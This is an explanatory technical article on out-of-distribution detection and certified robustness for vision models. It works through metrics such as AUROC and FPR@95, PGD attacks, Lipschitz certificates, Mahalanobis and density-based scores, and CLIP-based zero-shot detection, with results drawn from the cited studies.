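# Out-of-distribution detection and formal robustness guarantees for large vision models

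## What out-of-distribution detectors and robustness certificates each promise

Out-of-distribution detection and certified robustness are two lines of research on the reliability of machine learning models, and much of the work in both concerns image classifiers. Developers report a classifier's accuracy on test images of the same kind as its training images, each showing one of the classes in its label set. In use, the classifier may also receive images that show none of those classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of users uploading selfies to a food classifier. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag such images. An attacker may also change the classifier's answer by altering an ordinary photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that the answer for a given image stays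 the same under every alteration up to a stated size.

### From pixels to class probabilities

Most large vision models are Transformers, a type of network first developed for machine translation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the design to images with as few changes as they could and called the result the Vision Transformer (ViT). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The ViT cuts the image into square patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, there are 224 × 224 / 16² = 196 of them, with 768 numbers in each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes one vector that doesn't represent a patch, called the class token.

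These 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers in the Base model or 32 in the Huge model. The main operation in each layer is attention, which updates every vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the sequence, so information from one corner of the picture can reach any other corner in a single layer. The weights depend on the vectors themselves. By the last layer, the class token's vector contains information from the whole image, and this final vector is the image's embedding. It has 768 numbers in the Base model, which has 86 million parameters, and 1,280 in the Huge model, which has 632 million.

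A final linear layer turns the embedding into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. ImageNet, the standard benchmark for large classifiers, has 1,000 classes and so needs 1,000 logits. The softmax function converts logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax gives every class a positive probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. If a network has only two classes, cat and dog, and is shown a photograph of an airplane, it must still divide all the probability between cat and dog. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) called it inappropriate to require a sum of 1 when unknown classes can appear at test time. The split between cat and dog need not be even, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training on cats and dogs rewards a network only for features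 that separate the two, and if the airplane happens to have some of those features, the network can label it with high confidence.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. Logits of 9 for cat and 5 for dog give cat a probability of 98.2%, and so do logits of 1 and −3. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) gives a short proof: adding a constant a to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(a), which cancels. An image that matches neither class, with low logits throughout, can therefore get the same cat probability as a typical photo of a cat. This is one reason many detectors use the logits or the embedding instead of the probabilities.

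### What counts as out of distribution

In-distribution (ID) images come from the same source as the training data and, for a classifier, show one of its classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images do not come from that source. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, notes that earlier literature had never formally defined the term and proposes a definition. A second distribution is OOD if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of its probability and a vanishing amount of the ID probability. The regions are sets of image–label pairs, so a car is OOD for an animal classifier because the pair "car picture, car label" has no probability in the training source. But a detector receives only the picture. A photograph of a dog sitting in a car could be labelled "dog", which is ID, or "car", which is OOD, and no detector can be right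 under both labels.

Images can differ from the training data in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent. Semantic shift means a new class of object, such as a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class. Covariate shift means a known class with a changed appearance, such as familiar road users at night. Semantic shift changes the distribution of classes, P(Y), and therefore the distribution of images, P(X), while covariate shift changes only P(X). Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift because a dog in a maliciously altered photograph is still a dog.

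Researchers disagree about whether a detector ought to flag covariate shift at all. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some papers left covariate-shifted images out of their tests and others counted them as OOD. They fairly object to both practices because the main aim of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training data, and a detector that rejects every blurry dog works against that aim. Zhang and colleagues accordingly count blurry dogs as in-distribution, and most benchmarks reserve "OOD" for images that show none of the model's classes. There are sensible exceptions, such as in medical imaging, where an operator may want the model to refuse anything that differs from its training images, whatever the cause. The same detector can therefore be rewarded under one convention and penalised under another for flagging the same night-time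 photograph, so its score means little unless the reader knows which convention the testers used.

Benchmarks further divide OOD images into near-OOD, which closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD, which do not. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplane and bird, Zhang and colleagues divide them by content, counting photographs of other objects as near-OOD and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. This doesn't work for ImageNet, because almost any image resembles something in its thousand varied classes, so there they sort whole datasets by how badly existing detectors perform on them. The practice is defensible, but it means that "near-OOD" on ImageNet refers to images that were hard for the detectors the benchmark's designers tried, and that detectors do worse on near-OOD images partly by construction. There is also no natural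 border between near and far. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) measures both kinds of shift in degrees, but even separating the two kinds is difficult, because beach and snow are background in many datasets but class labels in ImageNet-21K, the larger parent of ImageNet.

OOD detection also differs from selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by the source of the image, with selective classification handling uncertainty about ID images, whose correct class is among those the model can choose.

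### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image a number, and a threshold turns the number into a verdict. Suppose that higher means more likely ID, and that five ID images and five OOD images receive these scores:

- ID: 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60
- OOD: 0.92, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20

AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The five ID images and five OOD images form 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.95 score higher than all five OOD images, those at 0.90 and 0.80 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

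FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the detector must accept all of them to reach at least 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.60, the lowest ID score. Two of the OOD images score above it, at 0.92 and 0.70, so FPR@95 is 40%. The measure depends heavily on the least typical ID images. If the lowest ID score were 0.30 instead of 0.60, AUROC would fall from 84% to 76%, but FPR@95 would double to 80%.

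"Positive" in "false positive rate" here means ID, as in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017). Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions if the scores are also reversed, but FPR@95 is not. With OOD as positive, the threshold for the ten scores above is set to catch all five OOD images. It also flags three of the five ID images, so FPR@95 is 60% instead of 40%.

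AUROC and FPR@95 can change by very different amounts. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with crops from the Tiny ImageNet dataset as the OOD images, Liang and colleagues raised AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%, and the same change cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Detection is harder with larger label sets. Across 14 models with ImageNet as ID, Li and colleagues report an average FPR@95 above 60% for scores computed from the logits. AUROC fell to about 60% when they compared unknown-class images with ImageNet photographs that contain several known classes. These photographs are clearly ID, but the model's prediction is uncertain because several labels fit, so a detector that scores images by that uncertainty misclassifies them as unknown.

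Neither measure accounts for how often OOD images occur. If 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, a detector with an FPR@95 of 40% catches 60 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495, so only about one in nine of the images it rejects is OOD.

### Perturbations, attacks and certificates

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen to make the model fail on x + δ. Two norms are standard for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of δ as a vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A threat model specifies the changes that a defence has to withstand, usually all δ whose norm is at most a radius ε.

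The numbers are easy to misread. Take a 224×224×3 image with values from 0 to 1. An attacker who has an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and spreads it evenly over all 150,528 values can change each by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013. That is 0.33 of one grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The same budget on a single pixel would move its three colour values by about 74 levels each. An ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, on the other hand, lets the attacker move every value by four levels at once, and a perturbation that does so has an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In general, for an image with d values,

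‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A guarantee at ℓ2 radius 0.5 therefore neither implies nor follows from one at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. The first covers arbitrary ℓ∞ perturbations only up to a third of a grey level, and the second covers arbitrary ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.016.

To find a harmful δ, attackers use the same gradients that train the network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the answer is; an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives its update rule for the ℓ∞ norm:

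xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The attack starts from a random point within the radius. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to every pixel value, moves each value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. With α at one grey level and ε at four, a value can change by at most four levels. An earlier attack took only one such step, and later work showed that tests using it underestimated how vulnerable networks are.

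*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced PGD and also turned it into a defence. An inner search finds the perturbation with the highest loss, and an outer search finds weights that keep that loss low. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts why PGD was trusted: runs from many random starting points ended at similarly high losses, so PGD seemed to approximate the worst case for any attack using gradients. This is decent evidence about gradient searches, but it does not rule out a harmful perturbation that they miss. Attacked accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after an attack, is therefore only an upper bound on true robustness.

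A robustness certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation in the threat model changes the output in a forbidden way. Testing every perturbation is infeasible, so the proof has to use some property of the network. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the Lipschitz constant, a bound K on how fast the output can change relative to the input. Suppose a two-class network decides by the sign of its output. If the output for an image is 0.8 and K is 1, any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.8 changes the output by less than 0.8, which is too little to flip the sign.

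Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a stated radius. Correctness is a separate condition because a wrong prediction can also have a certificate. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If a model classifies 55 of 100 images correctly under PGD and has certificates for 40 of them, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. The other 15 images may be robust but the proof technique too weak to show it, or a stronger attack may cause the model to misclassify them.

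Deterministic certificates, such as those from a Lipschitz bound, hold with certainty. Randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the image, yields certificates that hold with a stated confidence, because the average is estimated from a finite sample. At 99.9% confidence per image, the expected number of false certificates over 1,000 images is at most one. The uncertainty comes only from the sampling, and a valid certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, including those chosen by an attacker.

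### Three questions that get confused

| Question | How researchers answer it | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this input unknown? | AUROC and FPR@95 over collections of ID and OOD images | The verdict on any one image, and kinds of OOD image outside the collections |
| Does the prediction survive small changes to this input? | Attacks on the classifier, or a certificate for this image | Whether the prediction is right, and whether the image shows a known class at all |
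| Does the detector's verdict survive small changes to this input? | Attacks on the detector, or a certificate for its score on this image | Whether the verdict was right to begin with |

A robustness certificate can be valid even when the input is out of distribution (OOD). If a cat–dog classifier labels an airplane "dog" by a wide margin, a certificate can prove that small changes to the image will not change that label. Adding an OOD detector helps only if the detector is also robust to attack. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) points out that existing detectors are susceptible to adversarial examples. An attacker can push the airplane's detection score over the threshold without changing its class label, and a certificate for the label does not limit that score. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of work that combines OOD detection and adversarial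 robustness, says that research has traditionally treated them as separate problems. It calls detection under attack "robust OOD detection".

Researchers usually use statistical tests to study whether an input is unknown, because nobody can specify which of all possible images show an unfamiliar object. They collect examples and count errors, so the result is an average over those examples. The other two questions concern a fixed function and an exactly specified set of images around one input, so researchers can prove the answer for one input at a time.

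## Distance scores on a pre-trained Vision Transformer

CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes, such as sunflowers, turtles and buses. It shares no classes with CIFAR-10, so researchers often train a classifier on CIFAR-100 and check whether a detector flags CIFAR-10 images as unknown. The test is near-OOD because both sets contain many animals and vehicles. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the best published AUROC on this test from about 85% to 96% using a Vision Transformer and an existing score.

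They started with a ViT already pre-trained to label ImageNet-21k images and fine-tuned it by training all its weights further on CIFAR-100, without any CIFAR-10 images. They tried two post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from a trained model without changing it.

### Two scores and a worked example

Maximum softmax probability is the simplest post-hoc score. It is the probability of the class that the model predicts:

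S(x) = max over k of pₖ(x)

The Mahalanobis score uses the embedding f(x) instead. The detector first computes the mean embedding μₖ of the training images in each class k. It then computes one covariance matrix C for all classes together, which records how far embeddings typically lie from their own class mean in each direction. With N training images, and μ(i) for the mean of the class that image i belongs to,

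C = (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ(i)) (f(xᵢ) − μ(i))ᵀ

S(x) = −min over k of (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's embedding to the nearest class mean. The method models each class's embeddings as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class.

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates. Four cat images lie at (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), and four dog images form the same pattern around (10, 0). The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). C has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the distance formula divides the squared difference in the first coordinate by 4 and in the second by 0.25. Now take two new images:

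- P at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25 from cat and 49/4 = 12.25 from dog. Its score is −2.25.
- Q at (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16 from cat and 100/4 + 16 = 41 from dog. Its score is −16.

Q is nearer to the cat mean than P by ordinary distance (2 against 3), but the Mahalanobis score ranks Q as far more suspicious because the training images hardly vary in the second coordinate. Softmax confidence ranks the two points in the wrong order. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier's probabilities are the ones these Gaussians imply, the log-odds of cat over dog are half the difference between the two squared Mahalanobis distances. The cat probability is then 99.3% for P and 99.9996% for Q. Q's unusual second coordinate adds 16 to both squared distances, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

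### Results on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

| Pre-trained model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-101, widened | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 front end | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
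| ViT-B/16, DINO pre-training without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

The Mahalanobis score beat softmax on every model. On the ViTs, softmax also beat the old record, except after DINO pre-training. A detector with an AUROC of 96% can still reject many known images. Fort and colleagues measure FPR@95 with OOD as positive, so it is the share of known images a detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. For the model with the ResNet front end, that share was 18.7% with the Mahalanobis score and 37.7% with softmax.

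They also tried the task themselves. In three sessions they went through 3,780 images, twenty at a time, and clicked on those that belonged to CIFAR-10, reaching an AUROC of 95.9%. The test was informal, and they do not claim that it measures the best a person can do. It helped them that ten classes are easier to remember than a hundred. But clicking gave only yes-or-no answers, so they could not raise their AUROC by ranking images by confidence. The similarity between their score and the model's 96% is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally good.

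Some of the remaining error comes from the data, because no detector can reliably distinguish certain CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by their content. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector scored as most familiar included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". CIFAR-10's "automobile" class also includes many vans, which CIFAR-100 puts under "bus", and CIFAR-10's trucks overlap with CIFAR-100's pickup trucks.

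### How much is the architecture, and how much the pre-training?

The two ResNets are convolutional networks, an older design that passes small local filters over the image. They were also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but the smaller one fell short of the earlier record of 85%, so pre-training on that dataset is not sufficient. Classification accuracy does not explain the gap either, since the larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 but had an AUROC more than five points lower.

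Attention doesn't explain it either. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into patches but combines them with fully connected layers, and it came within 0.2 points of ViT-B/16. Fort and colleagues' comparison shows that some architectures produce better embeddings for this task after the same pre-training. They also conclude that pre-training helps architectures like ViT and Mixer more than it helps ResNets. This is plausible, but the comparison includes no ViT or Mixer trained on CIFAR-100 alone, so it can't show how much either gained from pre-training.

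The labels used in pre-training also mattered. A ViT pre-trained with DINO, which uses no labels, reached 88.8%. The fair comparison is with the ViT whose fine-tuning stopped early, which reached 93.1%, because the two models have nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-100. Supervised pre-training therefore added about four points, although the two training methods differ in more than the labels.

A harder problem is that the pre-trained ViT could already recognise most of the "unknown" classes, because ImageNet-21k contains labelled dogs, cats, birds, ships and trucks. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 only removed these classes from the labels the model could output. CIFAR-10 images are still OOD by the usual definition, but the result is little evidence of how well the method detects objects that were also absent from pre-training, which are what many people mean by "the unknown".

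The experiments with a few known outliers support the same conclusion. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the ViT's embeddings with 110 classes, the 100 known ones plus the ten from CIFAR-10, and used the total probability of the known classes as the ID score. One image per CIFAR-10 class, ten in all, raised AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. The 98.7% result used a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100; without fine-tuning, one image per class gave 88.7%. An image–text model needed only the names of the ten classes to reach 94.7%. Such hints are useful if an operator knows which outliers to expect, but detecting unanticipated outliers is a different task.

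### Other post-hoc scores

The energy score is log(exp z₁ + … + exp zₙ), where z₁, …, zₙ are the logits. It keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, so logits of 9 and 5 give a score of 9.02, while logits of 1 and −3 give 1.02.

Relative Mahalanobis fits one extra Gaussian to all training embeddings, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. The result measures how badly an image fits the known classes after discounting how unusual it is overall. The k-nearest-neighbours score uses the distance to the k-th closest training embedding and makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. ViM finds the directions in which training embeddings vary most, measures the length of the part of a new embedding that lies outside them, and appends that length to the logits as the score of an extra "unknown" class.

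Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, compared these ideas and a new score of their own on a ViT-B/16 trained for ImageNet. They criticise the older scores for treating the embedding as an opaque block, in which many visual concepts share the same 768 numbers. They instead use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the embedding as 7,680 numbers, sets all but the 128 largest to zero, and learns to reconstruct the embedding from those 128. Each class has its own characteristic set of active numbers. An OOD image tends to activate the predicted class's set, but more weakly and more evenly than a real member of the class does. The detector keeps the 15% of numbers most active for the predicted class, rescales the image's values P and the class averages Q so that each sums to 1, and computes the divergence Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ).

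| Score on ViT-B/16 | FPR@95, near-OOD | FPR@95, far-OOD | AUROC, average of five OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.9% | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 70.5% | 31.9% | 84.1% |
| ViM | 73.8% | 29.2% | 86.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.1% | 30.0% | 87.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65.4% | 28.8% | 87.6% |
| Sparse activation profile | 65.2% | 24.8% | 87.3% |

The gap between softmax and the other scores is large, and the differences among the rest are mostly small. The new method has the lowest FPR@95, but relative Mahalanobis, which needs no extra network, has a higher AUROC. Oh and colleagues chose some settings partly from sweeps over detection performance, which may inflate a lead of this size. On a Swin Transformer, which computes attention within local windows, relative Mahalanobis was ahead on both measures. All six scores accept at least about two thirds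 of the near-OOD images.

### Why the length of an embedding upsets the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score fails badly on some strong models. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of hand-checked OOD images. A ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 31.3%. A SwinV2 model was more accurate, at 87.1%, but its FPR@95 was 58.2%.

They traced the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. Vectors drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions have nearly the same length. For example, if a vector has 1,024 independent Gaussian values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its length is about 32 and falls between roughly 30.6 and 33.4 95% of the time. SwinV2's embeddings also have 1,024 values, but their lengths varied much more than the fitted Gaussians allow, both between classes and within them. The lengths of the ViT's embeddings roughly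 matched the theory.

On SwinV2, the length of an image's embedding largely determined its distance score. Longer embeddings received larger distances, whether the image was known or unknown. A threshold high enough to accept known images with long embeddings therefore also accepts unknown images with short ones. This explains why the method fails on plain black or single-colour pictures, which produce little activity in the network and therefore short embeddings. Detection got worse when Müller and Hein artificially shortened the embeddings of OOD images, and improved when they lengthened them.

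The proposed fix is to divide every embedding by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. All embeddings then lie on a sphere of radius 1 and differ only in direction. The classes also fit the shared covariance better. A measure of how far the spread of individual classes departs from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 and stayed at 0.05 for the well-behaved ViT. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, normalization consistently lowered FPR@95. The best result on NINCO was 18.4%, with a large ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network. These results are strong evidence for the explanation because it predicted which models would benefit.

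Full normalization is probably not the best choice for every model. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2026) replaces it with an adjustable parameter, β, that shrinks or stretches the embeddings' lengths without changing their directions. The study reports that this beats fixed normalization and that β can be chosen using only ID data. The choice is based on how concentrated each class's training embeddings are along their main directions and how many directions the data vary along locally. The study covers only models with ImageNet as ID, and the β chosen from ID data is not the best on every dataset.

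### DINOv2, CLIP and the earlier layers

Fine-tuning on the known classes may be unnecessary. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses features from six pre-trained models of the same size without further training, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. The two most relevant families here are CLIP and its relatives, which learn to match images with captions, and DINOv2, a successor to DINO that learns from images alone, partly by predicting patches hidden during training.

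With k-nearest neighbours, DINOv2 had an average FPR@95 of 29.3% on four common OOD datasets, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP. DINOv2 did better even though Zhao and colleagues reported the best of four scores for the CLIP family. They suggest that captions describe an image only as a whole, so training on them does little to make a model retain fine visual detail.

DINOv2 averaged 8.9% on two datasets that they describe as harder, one of them NINCO. That figure needs independent confirmation. If it is a plain average of the two, the value for NINCO is at most 17.8%, and an untuned model of modest size would beat the record that Müller and Hein report for a large fine-tuned one.

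When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four common datasets, whereas fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 had helped in the 2021 experiments. Both findings could hold if fine-tuning separates known classes better but weakens features that only matter for unknown ones. Li and colleagues raise a similar concern about features learned for classification. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the large number of classes, and propose splitting the classes into groups, each with its own copy of the network's last block.

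DINOv2's advantage also depends on the score. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of pre-trained model on the same four datasets with softmax-type scores, and DINOv2 had one of the higher baseline false positive rates. They mainly studied the layers before the last. They passed each layer's output through the model's existing final stage, as though the network ended there, and computed a score from the result.

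A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last layer. Averaging the scores of several layers helped, most of all for CLIP, whose layers differ in what they represent but tend to agree on the predicted class. Supervised ViTs gained almost nothing. To pick the layers without OOD data, Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose the combination whose scores on unlabelled ID images are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. For CLIP with a ViT-B/16, this reduced average FPR@95 from 42.3% to 30.7%. The rate rose on one of the four datasets, the scene photographs of SUN, from 37.4% to 45.6%. For textures it fell from 57.3% to 25.5%. Earlier layers may help more with surface appearance than with whole scenes, although two datasets are too few to establish that.

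### The training recipe changes which detector wins

The ranking of detectors depends on the training recipe as well as on the architecture and the pre-training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) summarises a study in which Krumpl and colleagues applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their ImageNet training recipe. No detector was best for all recipes. Average AUROC rose with the classifier's accuracy up to a point, then fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy through strong regularization, such as blending training images.

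Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran 22 scores on a small convolutional network trained from scratch and on a fine-tuned ViT, with four ID datasets and five training runs per setting. They grouped scores whose performance was statistically indistinguishable. For the convolutional network, scores based on the logits, such as energy, led on near-OOD images, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings moved ahead as the images became less similar to the known classes. The ViT showed no such progression, and its leading groups mostly contained scores that measure how much of an embedding falls outside the usual directions, including ViM. Normalizing the embeddings improved the Mahalanobis score in 61% of the ViT comparisons but seldom brought it into the leading group. On ImageNet models, the normalized version was the best detector in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

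Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor to shortlist the scores likely to suit a given model, using the geometry of the training embeddings and the classifier's weights but no OOD images. When transferred from one convolutional network to another, the predictor cut the excess error over the best available detector by 55 to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. On fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists of the same length did about as well as the predictor's. There is still no dependable way to choose a detector for large vision models without OOD examples.

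### Density models for driving

Driving can involve semantic and covariate shift at once, so *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) counts both as OOD, unlike most benchmarks. Its method extracts features of the training scenes with a foundation model, a large model pre-trained for general use, and estimates how densely those features fill each region of the feature space. A new scene whose features fall in a sparse region counts as OOD. The monitor does not need access to the internals of the driving network, which may be proprietary.

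The Mahalanobis score is a simple density model, with one Gaussian per class and a common shape. Keser and colleagues had no single class label per scene to work with, and tried more flexible models. A Gaussian mixture adds up several clouds, each with its own shape. A normalizing flow is a network g that maps the features reversibly onto a standard Gaussian N. The density of a feature vector f is

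p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J(f)|

where J(f) is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant accounts for how much g stretches or compresses space around f.

They fitted these models to Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, and compared its validation images with four main OOD sets. The strongest combination was a flow on features from Grounding DINO, an object detector that finds objects described in text. The table gives FPR@95.

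| Detector | Real road obstacles | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours on a segmentation network | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm, a gradient-based score, on the same network | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Flow on a Swin Transformer trained on ImageNet | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Flow on Grounding DINO's Swin Transformer | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

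The first two rows differ from the last in both the features and the score, so comparing them with it can't separate the two effects. The third row is a better comparison because it uses the same type of network and the same density model as the last. Between those two rows, richer pre-training cut the error on real obstacles from 44% to 16%. The density model mattered just as much. With average cosine similarity in place of the flow, Grounding DINO's FPR@95 on the synthetic objects was 83%. DINOv2, which was so strong on ImageNet, did poorly here, with an FPR@95 of at least 54% even in dense fog. Keser and colleagues found the best combination of features and score by comparing many on the test sets themselves, so its numbers are likely to be somewhat optimistic for a new kind of road.

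Fainter and more natural changes were also harder to detect. The same flow missed 36% of the images in light synthetic fog and 35% in real rain. A miss in light fog is a fault only if the driving system can no longer see well enough.

Keser and colleagues tested this indirectly. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of an image, ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset, and ranked that dataset's images by their density under the flow. For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6% on all images and 49.4% on the quarter most similar to the training data. The network did better on familiar scenes, even though the monitor had never examined it. But a car can't discard three quarters of its images, and removing only the least familiar quarter raised the overlap by just 1.2 percentage points.

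## Zero-shot detection with image–text models

Detectors based on Mahalanobis distances, nearest neighbours or normalizing flows all need example images of the known classes. A detector built on an image–text model can work from the names of those classes alone. Researchers call this zero-shot detection.

### Classification by name

CLIP, the model that most of this research uses, has one encoder for images and one for text. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training aligned each image's embedding with the embedding of its own caption, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

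cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

To build a classifier, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat" and computes the sentence's embedding. The classifier predicts the class whose sentence is most similar to the image, so a new task needs only a new list of names. Detection scores designed for CLIP that rely on softmax outputs do not carry over directly to some of its successors, such as SigLIP, which uses a sigmoid instead (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, 2024).

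A zero-shot classifier has no training set of its own, so "in-distribution" (ID) needs another meaning. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai et al., 2022) defines the ID classes as those on the user's list, regardless of CLIP's pre-training data. If the list is "cat, dog, horse", a zebra is OOD, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of zebra photographs and would label this one correctly if "zebra" were on the list.

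### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues' score, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), is the softmax confidence computed from similarities. With sₖ for the similarity between the image and the k-th of K names,

S(x) = max over k of exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies differences, and a lower value magnifies them more. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1. Here are three images with invented but realistic similarities:

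| Image | cat | dog | horse | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cat in a garden | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.349 |
| Sheepskin rug | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.337 |
| Saddle | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.355 |

Highest similarity alone ranks the rug as more familiar than the cat. MCM correctly reverses this order because the rug matches all three names about equally. The saddle still gets the highest MCM score of the three images because it resembles one known name and not the others.

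All the scores are close to 1/3, the lowest value possible with three names. When the similarities differ by much less than τ, the score is approximately

S(x) ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (highest similarity − average similarity)/τ)

MCM at τ = 1 therefore ranks images almost exactly by the difference between their similarity to the best-matching class name and their average similarity to all the names. Raising τ further compresses the scores but hardly changes their order, which fits Ming and colleagues' finding that τ = 10 worked about as well. At a very low τ, the score depends mainly on the gap between the two best matches. A photograph that matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well would then score about 0.5, even if it clearly showed a dog.

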